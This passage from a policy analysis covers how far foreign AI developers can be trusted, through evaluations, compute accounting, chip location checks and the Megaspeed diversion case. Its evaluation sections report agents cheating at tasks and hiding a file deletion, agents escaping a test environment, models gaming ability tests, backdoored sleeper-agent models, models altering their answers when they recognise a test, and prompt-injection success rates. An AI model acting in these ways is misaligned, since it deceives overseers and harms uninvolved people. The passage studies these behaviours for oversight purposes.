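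An independent audit of Kimi K3 suggests that such choices matter a great deal. Agarwal (2026), of Anzen Research, compared the model on Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and a filter active, with the published weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The results differed so much that he considers single summary figures "not stable enough for policy use". The direction of a large difference is more reliable than its size, so an official has reason to be wary of a ratio such as "12 times" unless she knows how the testers set up each model.

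Joint testing with another government makes the results a little more credible, since British staff had less reason to flatter American companies. Publishing the weights helps more, because it lets a sceptic in Paris or Beijing rerun the public tests on the same model. Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, which CAISI keeps secret so that developers can't train on the answers.

### Does nationality predict behaviour?

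On 1 December 2026 the American security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker covers 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, and has results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

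OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two worst models were also American, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst.

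The American models' cheating rates range from well below the lowest Chinese rate to well above the highest, so an official who knew only that a model was American could predict very little about how often it cheats. Knowing the company isn't a reliable guide either, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

For resistance to planted instructions, whether a model's weights are open seems to matter more than its developer's nationality. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that open models did much worse than closed ones on that test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed planted instructions within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so 64.7% of the time. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%. If nationality were the main cause, Nvidia's model should have done better than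 Moonshot's. Openness may not be the cause either, since the companies with the best closed models also tend to have the most money to spend on defending them.

These figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank are not meaningful. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers and is building more with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor scores suggest that Gray Swan has not favoured it. The press accounts of the cheating test name only American and Chinese developers, so they are of little use to an official assessing a French or Korean company.

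### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

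For an open-weight developer, leaving a dangerous skill out of a model is a more sensible precaution than teaching the model to refuse. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals fairly easily, but restoring a missing skill requires finding suitable material and training the model on it. A capable intelligence service could do that, but many petty criminals couldn't.

The step probably also removed some useful ability, since the techniques for attacking software overlap with those for repairing it. Because developers compete on test scores, one with no concern for misuse would have had little reason to accept that loss. But the step removed only about a sixth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement over the previous model, so an attacker who switched to it still gained a far better tool. Moonshot may also have had commercial reasons. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*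 (2026) places the decision amid growing fears of AI-driven hacking, and a company that wants foreign customers would like to look responsible.

Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) pointed out at the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could verify the figures until the company released the weights, which it promised to do on 4 November. With the weights, anyone can test whether the model scores about 81%. But Moonshot kept the version with the reported 90.5% score to itself, so outsiders still have to take its word for how much it sacrificed.

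The episode is therefore a reason to trust Moonshot somewhat more to test its models for dangerous abilities and act on the results, which is one meaning of "trustworthy". It has no bearing on whether Moonshot would resell chips or could refuse an order from the Chinese government. Kimi K3.1 Pro's poor result on planted instructions is also a reason not to assume that a developer careful about one danger has dealt with the others.

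### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

A careless company can produce a well-behaved model. OpenAI had the lowest cheating score in December, but in July its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A test of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't measure how well OpenAI contains its experiments.

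Models also cheat on tests of ability, which can make their scores misleading. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts by 22 models at a set of hacking tasks. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's files. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of records from the same set of tasks, which CAISI used for several of its evaluations. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's ability tests. An official could therefore overestimate how dangerous a model is unless the testers read the records of what it did.

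A more serious problem is behaviour that testers never trigger. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reported that they had trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A hostile developer could choose a much more obscure trigger, such as the name of a particular ministry, and even testers with the weights don't yet have a reliable way to find it. CAISI's evaluations measured weaknesses that anyone could exploit, so a good score on them doesn't rule out a deliberate trap.

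Models also increasingly recognise tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence on that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself found that recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of the model's audit records. Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

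Chinese models also recognise tests and adjust their answers. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports work by Neo Research, which placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers 60% of the time, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. The researchers attribute DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning. If they are right, tests become less reliable as models improve, and officials need tests most for the more capable models.

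LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even on tasks that had none. A model that treats every task as graded might behave much the same in tests and in use, which would make its test results more representative. Or it might produce work designed to satisfy a grader, even when that makes the work less useful to the user.

Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence about a model. During a hacking evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. In their replications, it also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would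 harm real people. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

A failed test is hard to explain away, but a model might pass because it is safe, because it recognised the test, or because the testers didn't find the trigger for its harmful behaviour. An official should give a pass more weight when she is worried about carelessness by the developer than when she is worried about deception.

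### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Even a perfect test is of little use if customers receive a different model. When the weights are open, customers can easily check that they have the model that was tested. The tester publishes the results with a hash of the weights file, which is a short string that changes if any number in the file changes. Anyone who installs the model can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two. A match shows only that the weights are the same, so users also need to know which instructions, settings and filters the tester used.

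A model that runs on the developer's servers is harder to match to a tested copy. CAISI did a rough version of this check in reverse, to make sure its own copy of GLM-5.2 represented Z.ai's. It ran the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. This check would catch a faulty installation, but two models with the same science score can respond very differently to a request for help with a weapon.

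A better method is to keep a reference copy of the tested model and send the same questions to it and to the public service. The tester should use an ordinary customer's account, so that the developer can't give the questions special treatment. Answers vary by chance, so the tester needs many repetitions to tell a changed model from random variation. The tester also has to repeat the comparison after every update. Even then, a developer could still switch models for one particular customer.

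Stronger guarantees require the developer's help. An auditor inside the company could compare the model file on the servers with the one the testers used. Some processors can also produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, which an outsider can check remotely, provided the hardware is sound and the developer has included every server. A government that supplies chips could make either arrangement a condition of the licence and require the developer to report any change to the model before customers receive it.

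## Compute accounting

An official can test only the models she knows about, so a developer could hand over one well-behaved model and train another in private. But training a large model takes thousands of chips running for months. Buying those chips leaves invoices, and running them uses a lot of power. Compute accounting relies on these traces. The developer declares its chips and the work it has done on them, and an outsider checks that the declared work accounts for the chips' capacity.

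### Leaving no room for a secret project

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes its argument about states that distrust each other, but a government could apply it to a single foreign developer. The verifier checks whether each declared model came from the code and data the developer named, and whether it passes the tests the rules require. She also looks for undeclared computing, which could take place during unexplained hours on chips she knows about or on chips she doesn't. If the declared work is permitted and she can rule out undeclared work above a certain size, the developer can't be running a secret project above that size.

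Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium on a similar principle. But a chip can do any amount of work if it runs long enough, so compute accounting has to cover running time as well as hardware.

A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100s has 3.65 million chip-days available in a year. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and a developer training a large model might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Illinois audit law starts to apply, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A verifier who has confirmed what the chips were doing for just over a fifth of the year can rule out a hidden run that large, because too little time remains.

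Smaller runs are much harder to rule out. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours (116,000 chip-days) on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. To rule out a secret run of that size, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of the year's chip-days.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which the method handles well. This limit exempts universities and small companies.

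### From the invoice to the re-run

Compute accounting starts with purchase records. The developer lists its chips by serial number, and the official compares the list with the records of Nvidia and the server makers. A developer that falsifies an invoice risks being caught, because the seller has its own copy. Second-hand chips are harder to trace, since a broker may have kept poor records or closed down.

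Someone then has to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could do this immediately wherever a developer lets them in, and suggests installing cameras to make sure that declared chips don't leave. Empty racks are easy to notice, as Indonesian officials found at Megaspeed's subsidiary. Inspectors need to look more closely at full racks, because labels with serial numbers are easy to fake. Recent chips can prove their identity using a secret key stored inside them, much as a bank card does.

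Counting chips reveals little about how they are used, so the developer also has to show which jobs ran on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. Big developers already keep much of this information because they need it to divide costs among teams and to resume training runs after a crash.

The verifier can test these records by repeating a small part of a training run. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the unfinished model. The verifier picks two neighbouring snapshots at random, loads the earlier one, trains it with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the later one. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of the original computation. The two results may differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. The verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and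 a dishonest developer will try to stay within that margin.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the job needed all the time the developer claimed. Suppose a developer reports that a run occupied 10,000 H100s for 90 days, when an efficient team would have finished in 60. The remaining 30 days are enough for about 10²⁵ secret operations. To catch this, the verifier needs a good estimate of how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

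### How many checks are enough

An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of a developer's declared chips are missing, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the same chance takes about 299 checks. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for 50,000 chips as for 5,000.

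A small share of a large fleet can still be a lot of hardware. One per cent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, more than the roughly 760 that bring a data centre under the November 2026 remote-access rule. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 760 chips were missing from a fleet of 100,000, an inspector would need about 390 checks, which would take a small team only a few days.

The formula assumes that each check is independent. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, and a smuggler would probably take the whole machine. An inspector who looks at all 64 chips in eight servers has in effect made only eight checks, and has a 34% chance of finding a 5% gap. She should instead check one chip in each of 59 servers. She also has to choose the servers herself and reach them before the operator can borrow replacements from another site.

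The same arithmetic applies to re-runs. If 5% of the stretches between snapshots are false, re-running 59 of them chosen at random will probably expose the fraud. Sampling is much worse at finding one short job that an employee slipped in among thousands, just as accountants who sample access records will probably miss a single theft.

### What fits under the American threshold

The November rule's threshold for serving companies from China and other embargoed countries, 12 million units of total processing performance, is equivalent to about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. Running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform

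760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is roughly a fortieth of 10²⁶. The 760 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, and a developer would need about 32,500 H100s to reach it in 90 days. But 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about five months. The threshold keeps a Chinese customer of one data centre far from the largest training runs, but still allows it to train a serious model.

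The calculation depends on whether the developer trains with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that can train with them would get about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations from the same chips. The chips' total processing performance would stay the same, because that measure takes the length of the numbers into account. It doesn't include memory. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, sets a separate limit on how fast a chip can read from its memory, presumably because that speed matters so much when a finished model is answering questions.

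Customers could also spread their work across several operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts data centres together only if they are linked, which Morrison Foerster takes to mean that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 chips, and each operator could truthfully report that it was under the limit. Training one model across ten sites is slower and more awkward than in one building, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to get easier. If the customer connects the sites itself, they might count as linked, though an operator may not know that its competitors have the same customer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the counting method in their comments, which the Bureau accepts until 19 January 2027.

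The rule at least gives data centre operators a reason to record how much computing each customer uses and who owns that customer, because they can't otherwise tell whether they have crossed the threshold. An official in another country could ask for the same records.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check a developer's account. They call these ways layers because each could, if fully developed, verify the whole account on its own.

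| Layer | How it works | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected traces of the code they run, which a verifier analyses confidentially | Simple versions common; matching traces to declared jobs needs research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy traffic between chips and compare it with declared jobs | Needs research; strongest versions need new hardware |
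| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and re-runs test the declared jobs | Needs research and secure computers for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Could start quickly; depends on who knows and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Could start quickly; depends on how well employees lie |
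| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather evidence from people, networks and intercepted signals | In use, but hard for anyone else to check |

Several layers of verification help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two layers each have a 70% chance of exposing a secret project. If they are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one succeeds. But if the developer's government can frighten employees into silence, whistleblower programmes and interviews will fail together, and a second layer adds very little. Threatening staff doesn't change a power meter's reading, which is a good reason to develop the technical layers even though methods that rely on people are easier to start with.

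Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical difficulty they identified, but expected that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had similarly judged that most of the mechanisms they studied would need years of research.

Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a few methods. One is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the rest of the data centre. Such a group can still answer customers' questions, because text contains little data, but it can't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Inspectors could enforce this with modest changes to existing equipment and without reading any of the developer's code. Another method is to attach a tamper-resistant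 processor to each chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

They also point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is encouraging for an official deciding whether to approve a chip sale, since a developer that wants the chips badly enough will usually grant that access. She can already insist on purchase records, surprise chip counts, customer logs, electricity bills and interviews. She can't yet rely on re-runs to expose a well-funded government that has helped a developer fake its records, so a licence shouldn't assume that they will.

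### Timing a signal

Inspectors can't always be in the data centre, so officials would like a way to tell between visits whether chips have moved. A satellite positioning receiver could report their location, but a smuggler can feed it false signals with a cheap transmitter. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing a signal is the most promising approach.

A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 1,500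 kilometres.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, but someone has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply justifies only a closer look, because an honest operator with a congested network would produce one too.

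Several landmarks together narrow down the area. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. The result is never exact, because cables rarely run straight and chips need time to sign their replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, gives a precision of about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either precision is enough to tell whether chips are in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres has them.

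The method works only if the chip's key stays secret. If a smuggler extracts it, a small computer in Johor can sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the timing will look correct. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and expect that chips would need better protection against tampering. A small reseller probably couldn't extract a key from a modern chip, but a national intelligence service might, and it would then have a strong incentive to do so for thousands of chips.

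CSET recommends combining signal checks with a small number of inspections. Signal checks are cheap and can run all the time, while an inspector can open a suspicious server and see whether it contains a chip. Neither method can show who is using the chip or for what, which IAPS treats as separate things to check.

### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips, and described it as optional. Wccftech reported at the time that the software could show which country a chip was in and that Nvidia had already demonstrated the technology in private. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. By then the software covered more than 100,000 chips.

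That is a small number compared with recent approvals, which allow G42 and Humain alone to buy up to a combined 70,000. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of chip models and no penalty for an operator that refuses. Nvidia has already used commercial pressure elsewhere. It now requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme before becoming official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

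According to Nvidia's technical description, the operator installs a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia's cloud service readings of temperature, power, errors and how busy each chip is. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can see what it sends. Once a day, each supported chip also signs a set of measurements that show whether it is genuine and whether anyone has altered its built-in software.

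The description doesn't explain how the software establishes location, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server readings and signal delays. An official would want to know how much the software relies on each, because the operator controls the server and could presumably falsify some of its readings, but can't speed up a signal.

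The signed checks work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software can monitor the older H100s and H200s but can't run signed checks on them. This seems to be more a product choice than a hardware limit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration with H100s, and in it the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that modern chips already have the feature that signal checks need. Nobody appears to have published a large trial in which a skilled team tried to cheat, so the error rates in real use remain unknown.

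Nvidia promotes the software as a way to catch smuggling, but the software's records of power use and activity may be just as useful for compute accounting. An official could use them to compare the hours a developer declared with the hours its chips were busy. But the records go to the operator, who can show them to American officials in an audit. Nvidia has not said whether it would share them at other times.

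### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Timing signals are only one of the mechanisms the Chip Security Act allows. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), periodic audits at the buyer's site would also be enough. The department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an operator can prepare for a periodic visit by moving incriminating equipment first. The objection is sound, because the sampling arithmetic fails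 if the operator knows when the inspector is coming. The department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the report. Eighteen days later it made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, regardless of its accuracy.

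Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support on 3 December for a set of chip bills that includes this one (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. None of the bills was law on 4 December, but passage looked likely.

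According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the tier rule of January 2025 required companies seeking National status to be able to show that chips had not left the country, for example by signal timing. The rule went further than the Chip Security Act in one respect, because a company had to show it could do this before it received the chips.

### Secrets, hidden chips and false records

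A developer has good reason to dislike this verification, because repeating part of a run requires its training code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. A French developer might reasonably fear that an American verifier would pass them to an American competitor. Baker and colleagues propose doing the re-runs on a small group of computers that both sides guard, so that the verifier learns only whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart consider such shared infrastructure hard to build, and it does not yet exist. In the meantime, a verifier could begin with counts and location checks, which reveal far less about a developer's methods.

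Baker and colleagues also worry that governments would use verification to gather information and power. They recommend restricting it to very large amounts of computing. If a device can both observe a chip and disable it, they suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses the device to punish.

The objection about undeclared chips is more damaging, because random checks of a list can't find a chip that isn't on it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Some hidden chips may never have passed through Nvidia. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that made over 90% of the world's most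 advanced chips in 2023.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips. Tracking would work quite well for a developer in Malaysia or Brazil, whose chips nearly all come from a handful of foreign suppliers, but much less well for one in China that can buy from Huawei.

Power use helps detect the largest training runs. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 32,500 chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would draw about 40 megawatts before cooling, which an electricity company would notice. The 760 chips under the American threshold need only about one megawatt, which wouldn't look unusual for an ordinary factory.

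False records are easier to deal with, because a developer would have to make several kinds of evidence agree. If it declares that its chips were idle in March while it secretly trained a model, its electricity bill will be too high, the chips' own activity records may contradict it, and the engineers who worked on the model will know. The developer could invent a computing job to explain the electricity use, but the job might not produce the declared results when re-run. Inventing code and data that pass a re-run is a known attack, and Baker and colleagues want more research on how to detect it. For now, an official should treat consistent records as good evidence of truthful reporting if the concern is a careless or moderately dishonest company, and as weaker evidence if the company has a government behind it.

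### Fears of a back door

Buyers have reason to ask what else a tracking feature could do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and referred to American proposals for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill doesn't require this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also argues that a signal check differs from a back door because the manufacturer discloses it and it gives no access to the customer's data. Companies would keep the location records, and could offer on-site audits instead of signal checks for data centres cut off from the internet.

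These answers address the bill, but they can't fully settle the worry about Nvidia. The company could add signal checks by updating the software built into its chips, which is part of their appeal. But a customer that accepts Nvidia's updates already depends on the company not to send a harmful one, and on the US government not to order it to. The bill draws attention to that dependence but doesn't create it. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would make buyers trust American technology less, and a French or Indian developer might hesitate for the same reason as a Chinese one.

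Verification equipment that both sides can inspect would be more convincing. The network taps and power sensors in Baker and colleagues' scheme sit outside the chip, so the developer's government could take a few apart before allowing them into the building. Independent engineers could also examine the published code of Nvidia's monitoring program, which would show what the program sends but not what the rest of the chip's software can do.

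### An accurate account of a dangerous model

If the inspectors have found every chip, the signals return on time and the re-runs match, the official has strong evidence that the developer has not diverted chips or hidden a large training run. This also makes tests of the developer's models more informative, because she has less reason to suspect that a more dangerous model is missing from the set. But she still doesn't know whether the models are safe. A developer could declare every operation of a run that produces a highly capable hacking tool, and then publish the weights.

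Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain level on a test, is useful only if someone has shown that the number or level is related to how dangerous the model is. Scher and Thiergart say better training methods are one of the main difficulties for verification, because these methods let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips. A compute limit that excluded dangerous models in one year may not exclude them two years later.

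Some of the worst outcomes also require very little computing. Copying a model's weights to a portable drive takes almost none, so a theft would not show up in the compute accounts. The thief could then run the model on far fewer chips than its maker needed to train it, possibly few enough to stay below any threshold. An official considering sharing weights should therefore rely more on an attack test of the recipient's network than on a flawless record of the recipient's chip-hours.

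## What past conduct shows

Past conduct is useful evidence because a company can tidy its data centre before an inspection but can't change what it did with last year's chips. However, somebody has to know what the conduct was. Nvidia and the authorities of four countries have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and none of them has publicly established whether it diverted any chips.

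### Vetting a company with no record

Megaspeed rents out computing power. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, said the chipmaker's review "did not find any red flags" when Megaspeed applied to become a customer about three years ago. He was answering a congressional aide, who had said that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company days earlier. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports the exchange from the transcript of Teter's interview with two House committees on 2 December 2026.

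New companies often have no revenue, but a change of owner just before a company asks for tightly controlled goods is a reason to look harder, since vetting is meant to establish who the buyer is. The absence of red flags is therefore better evidence about Nvidia's vetting than about Megaspeed. A Megaspeed affiliate later bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment, according to a New York Times report cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).

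The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), the main official account of the American side, doesn't describe that activity. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation into whether several companies had made false declarations about server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), no other country had asked them to investigate, and they learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only that June. Suspicion in two countries is stronger evidence than suspicion in one if the investigators reached it separately, though both investigations may have started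 from the same shipping records.

In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. These records can show how many chips a customer received and which server makers supplied them, but not where the chips went next. Teter told the committees that Nvidia's chips have no built-in tracking, and compared them to laptops and cars, whose makers don't know where their products end up either.

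### The boxes Nvidia didn't see

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that Nvidia staff had also visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence to support claims that chips had been diverted. When senators pressed him, he added that some boxes of chips had not yet been installed, and that Nvidia had the impression Megaspeed did not want some of them examined, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

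Teter said that Megaspeed had denied Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, and that he had then ordered the company onto Nvidia's "no sell" list, which happened in June 2025. The two accounts are consistent if Megaspeed admitted Nvidia's staff on some occasions and turned them away on others. Neither man claimed to know that chips had gone to China, and Teter said he didn't think he knew that "even today".

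The refusal is much more informative than the finding of no evidence. An honest operator might have chips in boxes because it was waiting for power or cooling, and it might turn visitors away to protect a customer's privacy. But its next delivery would depend on the visit, so it would have reason to allow one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of honest operators and 50% of diverters would refuse. An official who thought there was a 10% chance that a company was a diverter should raise that to about 53% after a refusal. A visit that covers only what the operator chooses to show should hardly lower the original 10%.

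Teter also said that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the "no sell" decision. No rule appears to have required it to. American investigators were already examining Megaspeed and may have found out anyway, but Nvidia's competitors, the server makers and other governments had no way of knowing. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, though lawyers could dispute whether an unopened box counts as such evidence.

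### The check of 24 June 2025

Officers of the US Bureau of Industry and Security carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. The US and Singaporean governments describe the visit differently. The US Department of Justice describes it as an enforcement action, conducted with Singaporean law enforcement, that included an interview with Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that the Americans carried out a voluntary check with Huang present, and that the Singapore police interviewed her the same day for their own inquiry. The police also impounded her passport.

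Neither government has published the result of the visit. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which it is unlikely to have done if the visit had cleared the company. The visit may have had little chance of clearing it. According to the ministry, companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. If the officers visited only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could read contracts and question managers but could not count servers that were supposed to be in another country.

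The Singapore police needed records from abroad, above all from the American server maker Super Micro, to find out whether the servers had moved on from Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The ministry says that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that Singapore received little help from American authorities, despite asking on 7 July 2025 and several times from September. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

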